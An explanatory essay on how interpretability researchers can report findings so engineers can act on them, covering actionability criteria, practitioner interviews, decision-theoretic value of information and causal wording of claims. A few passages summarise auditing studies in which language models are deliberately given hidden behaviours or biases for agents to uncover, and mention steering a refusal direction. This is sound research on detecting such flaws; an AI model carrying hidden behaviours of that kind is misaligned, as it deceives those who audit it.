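# How to present interpretability findings so that practitioners can act on them

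## Interpretability findings and the people who use them

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that explains how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A large language model predicts the next word of a text through billions of arithmetic operations, following rules that emerged in training rather than rules a programmer wrote. The engineers who run such a model see its inputs and outputs, and interpretability researchers study the computation between them. An interpretability finding is a result they state about how a model represents or computes something, together with the evidence for it.

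Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes quotes the wrong price, and a researcher finds that one component of the network copies the last number in the conversation, whatever that number refers to. The engineer who maintains the chatbot can move the price to the end of the prompt, or train the model on conversations that contain several numbers, and then check whether the errors stop. Many findings are much harder for practitioners (the people who build, deploy, audit or maintain models) to act on.

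Much of the older research explains single predictions, such as why a bank's model turned down one applicant. Mechanistic interpretability more ambitiously tries to reverse-engineer the network by breaking its computation into parts that a person can understand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, divide the methods into localizing, which identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, and steering, which manipulates those components to change the output. They complain that earlier surveys often blur the two. The difference matters to anyone who has to fix a model, because a researcher can locate a fault correctly and still have no way to repair it.

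### The main methods and what an engineer receives

While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its results to a running list that the network keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word). Leaving out some normalization steps, Zhang and colleagues write this as

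new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention part consists of several "heads", which carry information from one token to another. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, and its units are the neurons. Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can split the final prediction into the contributions of single components, and many of the methods rely on this. The raw activations are of little use to an engineer because they are thousands of unlabeled numbers.

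Attribution maps, called saliency maps when the input is an image, score each part of the input for its influence on one output. The engineer receives a heat map over the pixels or words, or a ranked list of input variables with weights. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, produce these weights for one case at a time.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, for instance whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. The probe gives a score for each input, and researchers measure its accuracy on test data. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

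Reading single neurons is hard because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of activations, a phenomenon that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

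where the f's come from a large learned dictionary and nearly all of the a's are zero for any given input. Each dictionary entry is a feature. The engineer receives a list of the features active on an input, each with a strength and a short label such as "legal French". A person or another model wrote that label after looking at texts that activate the feature, so it is a guess about what the feature represents. (Data scientists also say "feature" for a column of input data, such as a patient's age. "Input variable" avoids the confusion.)

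Activation patching tests which parts of a model causally affect its output. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copies the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, those activations carry information about the country. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a grid of effect sizes. From many such experiments, researchers assemble a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out one task. The engineer receives a diagram of heads and neurons with arrows between them.

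Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs. The researcher finds a direction v in the activations that is associated with a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and replaces the activation x with x + αv. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. The engineer receives the vector, a recommended strength and, if the researcher was careful, measurements of what else changed.

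### What makes a finding actionable

Any of these outputs can be correct without helping an engineer decide what to do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes judging interpretability work by what it lets people do. It defines work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action is a decision that somebody makes in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. A result that only helps other interpretability researchers do their own research does not qualify, and neither does a diagnosis of bad training data if the team had already decided to replace the data.

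Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researcher describes the action, and it ranges from "could inform safety research" to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation that shows a benefit outside interpretability.

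One line of research went from low to high on both concreteness and validation. Geva and colleagues (2021) proposed that the feed-forward layers of a transformer work like a key-value memory, in which the first half of a layer detects a pattern and the second half writes out the information associated with it. They did not recommend any action. Meng and colleagues (2022) used this view to develop and test a method for changing a single fact in a model's weights without retraining the model. Orgad and colleagues place work that proposes a specific action without testing it, such as a way to optimize training, between these two. They describe no work with low concreteness and high validation, presumably because an action can't be tested until someone has specified it. According to their companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), most existing work is low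 on both.

Who is to act also makes a difference. Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences, each of which needs a different kind of output.

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for modifying behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
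| Domain experts, such as clinicians | Check the model's reasoning; refine their workflow | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust behaviour | A high-level rationale in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries at the level of the whole system |

The rows differ in model access as well as vocabulary. Most of the methods require a model's weights and activations, so an engineer who uses a proprietary model through an API cannot apply a steering vector, however well the report explains it. She may still be able to use an explanation of when the model fails.

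Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that falls short, and it is typical of what circuit discovery produces. A developer trying to fix a bug cannot tell from it which inputs are affected, what goes wrong on them, or what to change. By contrast, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) studied language models that answer questions from a set of supplied documents, and found that the models attend more to the relevant documents even when they fail to use them in the answer. This finding is also about a network's internals, but developers can use it to fix a problem. When Peysakhovich and Lerer reordered the documents by the attention each received, the answers improved. An engineer with access to the attention scores can copy that procedure without knowing why the model overlooks documents.

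Agia and colleagues (2025) traced the behaviour of a robot's control model back to individual training demonstrations. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed the result. The finding was practically a list of demonstrations to delete. After they removed the harmful ones, the model reached state-of-the-art performance using 33% of the original data.

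To bring more work to this level, Orgad and colleagues end with a checklist of six steps:

1. Define a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the action and demonstrate its effects, where possible.
5. Evaluate in realistic settings, with large models and natural data.
6. Use success criteria that reflect practical use.

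*The Hitchhiker's Guide* illustrates the first step with a team that asks why its model makes up answers to medical questions, and whether the explanation can help make this happen less often, rather than announcing an analysis of attention patterns.

The last step contains most of the substance. A method for changing a model should beat a simpler baseline, such as a better prompt or ordinary fine-tuning. This is demanding, and Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The finding should also hold up under other random seeds and in other models, and the intervention should leave unrelated behaviour alone. For example, changing a neuron that controls the sentiment of a review may alter the tone but should preserve the facts. Orgad and colleagues add a test of what they call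 mechanistic faithfulness, which asks whether intervening on the named components produces the change that the explanation predicts. Where the finding is supposed to help a person use a model, the criteria are whether she does the task better, understands the explanation, and gets the same explanation when she asks twice. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still be unusable. A decision theorist would object that a team can satisfy all six items without knowing how much any particular decision improves.

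### How often findings reach practice

In 2025 the machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop on actionable interpretability. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This measure is rough, because a single reviewer's objection was enough and reviewers judge what a paper promises without seeing an engineer use it. The share may well be higher among interpretability papers in general, since people who submit to a workshop on actionability have every reason to stress the practical side of their work.

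Citations show a similar pattern. Mosbach and colleagues (2024) found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their concepts, and that most citations do not credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. (Mosbach and one of his co-authors, Geva, also signed the position paper.) Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since a new method alone can get a paper published, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Small models and artificial tasks add to the problem, as does the expertise needed to use the tools. Some sceptics think the problem is inherent in the subject, because faithful explanations must grow more complex as systems do, until nobody can use the explanations. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) sets out this position to answer it.

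What practitioners want is less well documented, and the two interview studies that come closest predate most current methods. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The practitioners worked on models for tasks such as assessing credit risk, predicting deaths in hospital and ranking advertisements. The study identified three roles. Model builders develop the model and connect it to the company's data. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, check whether it behaves as it should. Model consumers act on its outputs.

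Several of the complaints are about the form of the results. One data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because his results changed greatly with each new seed; he found SHAP more consistent, though still only an estimate. A data scientist in healthcare found that a ranking of the ten most important input variables doesn't help doctors if they can't act on any of them. The doctors she worked with wanted the five things they always look at, and it took her many conversations to find out what those were. Bank representatives wanted explanations that would help them turn a declined loan into an approved one. A consultant said that the strongest variables are usually banal, but the fifth or sixth may be something new that the business can influence. If he is right, a report that lists only the top few variables can leave out the most useful ones.

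The model builders knew that communication was a weak point. Some described a "curse of knowledge", meaning that they could not tell what their colleagues did not know. Others said that academic tools did not fit into their company's systems or could not handle the size of its data. Hong and colleagues conclude that interpretability in companies is largely a matter of communication between people in different roles. However, they recruited through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of the 22 interviewees described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the study reports the needs of doctors and bank staff mostly second-hand.

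For *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical. They struggled to formulate the problem that an interpretability method was supposed to solve, they depended on colleagues during the investigation, and teams with different functions had no standard way of working together. In a follow-up, seven practitioners responded to early design sketches, and Ashtari and colleagues concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who benefit from regular instruction in the methods while they work. It is therefore probably a mistake to leave out the explanation of a method because a report's readers are experts, although a study of one company is weak evidence about experts elsewhere.

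Neither study counted how often a finding changed a decision, and neither dealt with SAE features or steering vectors. Interviews also record what people say about their tools, which can differ from how well they use them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found this difference in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study of data scientists using two interpretability tools. More recently, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a paper from SAP and the Technical University of Munich, still described practitioners' perspectives on adoption as underexplored.

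### Bau's defence of curiosity

Some researchers doubt that usefulness is the right standard. David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, gave a short talk on the question in December 2025 and published it as a blog post, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He was responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), not to the position paper. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urged researchers to tie their work to a meaningful goal on the way to safe advanced AI, and to a "proxy task" that gives them empirical feedback on their progress.

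Bau replied with the history of Venetian glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which had enormous practical value. Galileo used Murano glass to build telescopes and showed the Venetian Senate how to spot ships hours before they came into view, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. By analogy, Bau argued, interpretability gives people their first chance to take apart a second example of intelligence, and they should ask what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use. He also values practical work such as detecting deception in AI, but he considers research that expands human understanding more important than either that work or the pure science he was defending.

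A reader objected in the comments that Galileo had not been idly curious, because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The concession narrows his claim by allowing that some questions deserve more curiosity than others, but it does not change his main point, that practical use is a poor guide to which questions those are. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made that point more sharply, in a version they called provocative, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world.

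Orgad and colleagues answer Bau directly and say that they do not disagree. They think exploratory work is necessary and that nobody should demand that every project be immediately useful, but they want the field to keep track of actionability as a yardstick. They also argue that actionability matters as much to curious researchers as to practical ones, because if an action based on a finding works, that is evidence that the finding describes the model and is not an artefact of the analysis. Nanda makes a related point in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He says that an objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, although a true insight may still turn out to be useless.

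The reply is convincing as long as actionability is used only to measure research, not to decide what gets published. The key-value view of feed-forward layers would have scored near zero in 2021, yet model editing grew out of it. A low score would have done harm only if reviewers had rejected the paper because of it. That kind of rejection is a real possibility, since Orgad and colleagues also want the community to reward actionable work, so Bau's worry stands on this point.

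His argument is about what researchers should study, though, and it doesn't justify presenting a finding to engineers as actionable when nobody has worked out how to act on it. Researchers can still include a curiosity-driven result in a report for practitioners, provided they state plainly that they have not proposed or tested any action based on it.

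## Starting from the decision the reader has to make

A researcher who recommends an action asks the engineer to choose it over her other options. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* (2026) that decision theory already describes such choices precisely, and that recent calls for practical interpretability ignore it. A team can pick a concrete task, as Orgad and colleagues ask in their checklist, and get a disappointing result without being able to tell whether the method failed, the task left no room for improvement, or the users were pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers scored.

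In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025; revised for ICML as Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) present a formal framework that measures an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. The framework is meant for evaluating methods, but a researcher can use it just as well before writing a report.

### Writing the decision down

The researcher has to specify five things. The states are the possible facts, unknown to the reader, that determine how her choice turns out. The actions are what she can do. The signal is everything she sees before choosing, including the finding. The scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of action and state. The prior is the probability of each state before she sees the signal. To calculate anything, the researcher also needs to know how often each signal occurs in each state. Hullman calls these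 frequencies and the prior together the information model.

In her example, an auditor wants to know whether a language model learned from toxic comments. The table lists this next to an invented case in which a company is deciding whether to release a fine-tuned support assistant.

| | Toxicity audit | Support assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| States | The training data included toxic comments, or it did not | The assistant has a serious fault, or it is sound |
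| Actions | Flag the model, or do not | Ship the assistant, or hold it back |
| Signal | An input text, the model's continuation, and the top SAE features with their labels | The result of an interpretability analysis, "flagged" or "cleared" |
| Scoring rule | 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one | Shipping a faulty model costs 10, holding a sound one costs 1, anything else costs 0 |
| Prior | Set by the experimenters, who assign a toxic or a non-toxic model at random | 20% chance of a serious fault |

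Hullman and colleagues ran a small version of the audit. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and trained a sparse autoencoder to supply the features. A language model, Qwen3-14B, described each feature in words and also acted as the auditor, sometimes with the top one to five features and sometimes without any. The setup is a useful template, but results from a simulated auditor are weak evidence about human auditors. The printed prompts also leave out the prior and the scoring rule, which Hullman says anyone doing such a task needs to know.

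To fill in the rows, you have to make choices that a phrase like "detect toxic training" leaves open. If only accuracy counts, wrongly flagging a clean model is as bad as missing a toxic one, which few companies would accept. Hullman suggests changing the state from "was the training data toxic?" to "does a fix based on the SAE features reduce toxicity on held-out tests?", which is closer to what the company wants to know. Similarly, a researcher who shows developers pictures of the concepts a model has learned could score the developers on how many concepts they identify or on how much they improve the model afterwards. Hullman and colleagues consider both scores valid but find the second more convincing evidence of practical value.

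### What an analysis is worth

Without any analysis, the support-assistant team compares the average loss from shipping with the average loss from holding. If it always ships, it loses 10 in the 20% of cases where the model is faulty, or 2.00 on average. If it always holds, it loses 1 in the 80% of cases where the model is sound, or 0.80 on average. Holding is therefore the better choice, even though the model is probably sound.

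Suppose that 20% of models are faulty. Analysis A flags 80% of faulty models and clears 90% of sound ones, while analysis B flags 60% of faulty models and clears 70% of sound ones. The team can use Bayes' rule to work out the chance of a fault after each result. A clears faulty models that make up 4% of the total (20% of 20%) and sound models that make up 72% (90% of 80%), so a model that A has cleared has a 4/76, or 5.3%, chance of being faulty.

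| Result | How often it occurs | Chance of a fault | Average cost of shipping | Average cost of holding | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 24% | 66.7% | 6.67 | 0.33 | Hold |
| A clears | 76% | 5.3% | 0.53 | 0.95 | Ship |
| B flags | 36% | 33.3% | 3.33 | 0.67 | Hold |
| B clears | 64% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.88 | Hold |

With A, the team ships the cleared models and holds the rest. It pays 0.40 on average for the faults that A misses and 0.08 for the sound models that A flags, in total 0.48. The value of information is the improvement over the best decision without the signal, here 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. Hullman and colleagues define it in terms of utility, where higher is better:

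R(V) = average over signals v of [ the highest expected utility of any action, given v ]

R(∅) = the highest expected utility of any single action, with no signal

value of information = R(V) − R(∅)

B doesn't help the team make this decision. The team should hold the assistant whichever result B gives, so its average loss stays at 0.80. B's result does carry information, because B flags faulty models twice as often as sound ones, and a significance test on enough models would confirm that. But if the team treats "cleared" as permission to ship, its average loss rises to 1.04, which is higher than if it had never read the report.

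The calculation also shows what the researcher should improve. With a catch rate of c and a clearance rate of k, acting on the result saves 0.8k − 2(1 − c) compared with always holding. B's catch rate is 0.6, so acting on its result saves nothing even if it clears every sound model. Reducing false alarms alone would raise B's accuracy without making it useful to this team, so the researcher should work on catching more faults.

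B's value depends on the prior. If only 10% of such assistants are faulty, always shipping has an expected loss of 1.00 and always holding has one of 0.90, so the two options are nearly tied and even weak evidence can change the decision. Following B then lowers the expected loss to 0.67, which is 0.23 better than always holding, even though the same analysis was worthless under the earlier prior. A researcher who reports only that B "is useful" or "is not useful" hides an assumption about the reader's situation. If she reports the catch and clearance rates, readers can calculate B's value with their own prior.

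Readers may also disagree about how bad each mistake is. In a choice between two actions, this matters only because it sets the probability at which the reader switches from one to the other. The support team switches at 1/11, about 9%, because it considers a shipped fault ten times as bad as a needless delay. Both results from B leave the chance of a fault above that level. At the original prior of 20%, B helps only teams that consider a shipped fault between 2 and 7 times as bad as a needless delay, while A helps at any ratio between 0.5 and 18. Most readers could decide whether to read on from a sentence giving those ranges. Hullman and colleagues recommend a more general version of this check when the scoring rule is in doubt. They compute the value of information for every possible switching point and report the worst case.

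*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a scoring rule from practice, for probes that classify requests to Google's Gemini models as malicious or not. To choose the score above which a probe raises an alarm, the developers minimized a weighted average of error rates. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on "hard negatives" a weight of 2, and false alarms on the benign prompts in their overtriggering tests a weight of 50. The last weight is ten times that of a miss because ordinary users should almost never trigger the alarm. In the support-assistant case, a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. A probe tuned for one of these purposes could therefore be a poor choice for the other, even if its accuracy is excellent.

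So far the team has had no evidence besides the finding, which is unrealistic. Suppose it already runs a behavioural test with the same error rates as A. If A and the test are wrong about the same models, A adds nothing, and the average loss stays at 0.48. If their errors are independent and the team ships only models that pass both, the loss falls to 0.23. The team can't tell which case applies from A's accuracy alone. A report should therefore include how often the finding disagrees with the team's existing checks, and which was right when they disagreed.

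Hullman and colleagues define the human-complementary value of information as how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from it if she already had people's own judgments. For house prices, they found that knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material improved an ideal estimate by 24.2%, measured as mean absolute percentage error, over knowing only the general distribution of prices. When the ideal estimator already had a person's guess, the same three facts improved the estimate by 9%, because the guess already reflected much of what they reveal.

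This kind of accounting has limits. Hullman and colleagues concede that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as which unusual start-up to fund, and that for others the measure of utility is itself questionable. Releasing a new kind of AI system may be such a decision, since nobody has a reliable rate of serious faults for it. An interpretability finding can also suggest an action that was not on the list. Few developers, for example, would have thought of reordering documents by attention before Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding. Formally, the researcher can include every conceivable fix among the actions and treat the finding as information about which one works, but in practice nobody can write that list in advance. The calculation therefore suits decisions to ship, hold or flag better than the search for a repair.

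### The ceiling on what an explanation can add

Hullman claims that, for the usual kinds of explanation, changing the method does not change the value of information. The task sets an upper limit on performance, and heat maps and lists of features cannot raise it.

Suppose the support team looks at a customer's message, the assistant's reply, and a heat map of the words that influenced the reply. Software computed the heat map from the message and the reply. An ideal reasoner who has both, and who knows how messages, replies and faults go together, has already drawn every conclusion that the heat map could support. Hullman and colleagues write this as

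R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction).

The proof uses a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the derived signal cannot be worth more than the original for any decision. Statisticians call the derived signal a "garbling" of the original, even if it is much easier to read.

Before running an expensive study, a researcher can use this limit to check whether an explanation could help. She estimates how well an ideal reasoner would decide with the input data and how well it would decide with the prior alone. If the two estimates are close, no explanation of those data can help much, and she should look for another decision to support.

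However, the proof covers only explanations that can be computed from the input and the prediction. SAE features and probe scores also depend on the model's weights, which are what an auditor is unsure about. Two support assistants could give identical replies to every test message even if one has a fault that only a rare phrase triggers. Nobody could tell them apart from the transcripts, but their activations might differ. Hullman describes the ceiling in one sentence as the information in the model's inputs and outputs, and in the next as the model's information. The second version holds, since nothing computed from a model can contain more information than complete knowledge of the model. But it is a much higher ceiling, and an engineer who reaches the model through an API has far less information than that.

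Real readers also lack the ideal reasoner's unlimited time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because an interceptor with unlimited computation could decrypt it. Without unlimited computation, the encrypted text is nearly useless to her. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to the prediction methods an observer can use, and on this measure decryption creates information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point using the example of mathematicians, who learn new things from axioms they already had.

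Hullman and colleagues do not deny this. If an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner but helps people decide better, it must be compensating for some human shortcoming, and Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should say which one. Some readers misjudge the probabilities because the raw data are hard to interpret, and a good summary can bring them closer to the right estimate. Others have the right probabilities but choose badly, for instance under time pressure, and an explanation may help them judge whether to rely on the model's prediction in a given case.

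A reader who doesn't know how inputs, predictions and faults are related can't judge an explanation, so the report has to tell her how likely the model is to be faulty. An engineer who has debugged a dozen support assistants may be able to use a list of active features as it stands, but a release manager who has never seen such a list needs to read that two thirds of the models with this result turned out to be faulty.

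Researchers have begun to measure how much access to a model's internals adds in practice, using models in which they deliberately plant a flaw. *Pando* (2026) tests whether "white-box" methods, which use internals, help to predict a model's behaviour better than "black-box" methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. Both kinds of method get the same budget and the same transcript of questions and answers. Otherwise, a white-box tool can look good merely because its user asked better questions. When the models explained their behaviour faithfully, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method.

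*AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent tools for discovering a model's hidden behaviour and allowed it ten guesses. The best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones. On one group of models, the white-box tools still raised the average success rate to 46.9%, from 40.2% with plain conversation, but on another group they made little difference. A team that already has a good black-box procedure should expect less from a white-box tool than a comparison with plain conversation suggests.

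*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a signal and its reader need separate attention. The study planted biases in 163 candidate models for clinical use and asked an auditing agent to find them. It separately measured how much relevant information a tool's raw output contained and how well the agent did with the tool. Each request to look at a model's internals used up two of the agent's limited turns. All three white-box tools helped the agent find biases about race, but steering lowered its success on biases about age by 0.21. An ideal reasoner could ignore an unhelpful signal, so seeing it would never hurt her performance, but a reader with limited turns can waste them or be misled. Hullman and colleagues account for this by measuring an explanation's behavioural value, which is the change in people's performance when they receive it and can be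 negative.

### From "debugging" to a stated use

Many interpretability papers name an aim too broad for any of these calculations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that researchers optimize narrow technical objectives while claiming that their methods help with "debugging" or "trust". They propose treating interpretability methods as diagnostics. Doctors use an X-ray to find a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor to detect an irregular rhythm, but they don't expect either to let them "understand" a patient's health. An interpretability method should likewise come with a stated use, and Chen and colleagues regard it only as a potential diagnostic until someone has tested it for that use.

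Chen and colleagues call the stated use of a method its target use case, and expect researchers to define it together with the people who will use the method. In their main example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that finds objects in photographs. "Debugging" could mean looking for spurious correlations or for bad behaviour on unusual inputs, among other things. When the researchers ask what worries her, they learn that the model may be relying on other objects in the picture instead of the one it is supposed to find. It might report a tennis racket because there is a person in the picture. The aim is now to detect spurious correlations between two objects that usually appear together. Chen and colleagues treat objects that rarely appear together as a separate case, where the reliance is harder to notice because there are so few pictures to check.

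The team chooses a method only after that, and it should first show that simpler diagnostics are not enough. For the tennis racket, an obvious diagnostic is to run the model on photographs of rackets with nobody holding them. If the errors appear there, the data scientist has her answer without any interpretability method. If she has no such photographs, the team can look for a suitable method, such as a saliency map, and test whether it helps her spot this problem.

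A target use case specifies which property of the model the researcher should look for, but not what the data scientist will do about it. Suppose she can either release the model or spend two weeks collecting pictures of rackets without players and retraining. The state is whether the model relies on the player, and she has to weigh two weeks of work against missed rackets. She can now judge, as the support team did, whether the method is accurate enough to be worth using, which she could not do when she knew only that it "helps with debugging."

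Even the claim that a method "detects spurious correlations" can be too broad. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on signals planted in the data, then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, concept activation and rankings of influential training examples. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the planted signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Feature attribution could also suggest that a model relied on a spurious signal when it did not, a false alarm that would waste two weeks of the data scientist's time.

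*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a different way to score explanations for unknown signals and concludes that some explanations may work after all. The disagreement matters a great deal to an engineer who hopes a heat map will reveal a problem nobody has thought of, but not much in the tennis example, where the data scientist already suspects the player and knows where to look. A report on such a method should therefore state whether the researchers tested it on problems users already suspected, problems they did not, or both.

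## How strongly a finding may be worded

A researcher could write "this component copies the last number in the conversation" about the shop's chatbot after several different experiments. She may have noticed that the component is active whenever the chatbot quotes a wrong price. She may have switched it off and counted fewer wrong prices. Or she may have replayed one customer's conversation with the component off and got the right price. The engineer needs to know which she did, because observing the component alone gives no evidence that changing it would help.

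### Three strengths of claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Each rung corresponds to a different question, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The numbers in the table's example sentences are invented.

| Strength of claim | Question | Experiment it needs | Model sentence |
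|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go together with B? | Record activations without changing them, for example with a probe, and test on new inputs | "On 500 test conversations, the activity of head 7 predicted with 91% accuracy whether the quoted price was wrong." |
| Effect of an intervention | Does changing A change B? | Patch, steer or switch off the component on many inputs and compare the outputs with those of the unchanged model | "Switching off head 7 reduced wrong prices from 12% to 4% on the same 500 conversations." |
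| What would have happened otherwise | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | Replay the recorded case with A changed, and state what stays fixed | "In the conversation of 3 March, the chatbot would have quoted the right price with head 7 off and everything else the same." |

An association is enough evidence to justify an alarm. If the activity of head 7 reliably predicts wrong prices, the shop can hold those replies for a person to check, regardless of what the head does. Claims about how the model works need more evidence than an association. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a probe reads the sentiment of a text from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. The researcher may write that sentiment is decodable from that layer, but the probe alone is not enough evidence to write that the model represents sentiment there.

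A repair needs evidence from an intervention, but researchers often claim more than that evidence supports. If switching off head 7 reduces the errors, then head 7 contributes to them under the tested conditions. Other components may contribute just as much, so the result doesn't justify calling head 7 "the mechanism behind the wrong prices". Researchers can also wrongly rule out a component because switching it off leaves the output unchanged. Other components sometimes compensate for the one that was switched off, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the hydra effect.

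Names for steering vectors carry a similar risk. Suppose a researcher derives a vector by comparing honest answers with dishonest ones, and the honest answers also happen to be more formal. The vector may make replies both more honest and more formal, and she cannot tell from this experiment whether to name it for honesty or formality. She would have to test it on examples in which the two do not go together.

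Counterfactual claims, which say what would have happened otherwise, matter when someone has to explain a single incident, such as a customer's complaint. Joshi and colleagues consider these claims largely unverifiable at present, and argue that most of those made in the field rest on interventions alone. Their view is probably too pessimistic for the simplest case, because an engineer can replay the same conversation with the same random seed and head 7 turned off. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the effect of one component on one input, for one fixed change, as exactly computable.

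A claim about what a model would have done is much harder to support when it refers to a concept instead of a component. To say what a chatbot would have answered "if it had not mistaken the order number for a price", a researcher has to know which activations carry that mistake and nothing else.

Joshi and colleagues also assigned common phrases to the rungs. "Predicts", "correlates with" and "is decodable from" express associations. "Causally affects", "mediates" and "is sufficient for" express the effect of an intervention. They put "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" on the top rung, because a reader may take these words to mean that the account is complete or unique. But their own usage isn't consistent, since the checklist at the end of their paper lists "X encodes Y" as an association. If specialists in causal language use "encodes" in two senses, an engineer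 can't tell which one a researcher means, so it is better for researchers to write what they measured.

### How often the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out how common the problem is, using 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Under human oversight, Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, extracted its claims, and rated both the rung that each claim's method supports and the rung that its wording suggests. The researchers counted a gap whenever the wording suggested a higher rung than the method supported.

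Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). In 41.1% the wording was one rung too high, typically because researchers used patching and then wrote about "the circuit". In 12.4% it was two rungs too high, as when researchers trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the pattern. The gap rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. Joshi and colleagues single out the work on probes for Gemini as well worded. Phrases such as "probes fail to generalise" describe how a tool performed without making claims about what happens inside the model.

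The ratings count "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they count "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper later allows for other circuits. When Joshi and colleagues removed the 12 gaps that depended only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%, and they report 47–54% as their robust result.

That range looks too narrow. When seven language models rated the same claims again under a fixed procedure, the share with a gap ran from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% this time. The models' agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the study had set in advance. The models may also share biases from similar training data. It is safer to conclude that between a third and two thirds of the claims can be read as stronger than their methods support.

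A finding may still be true when its wording is stronger than its evidence. One of the papers that Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate the ratings referred to "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, on weaker evidence than the phrase implies, but several groups have since replicated its results.

### Why a good score does not establish a cause

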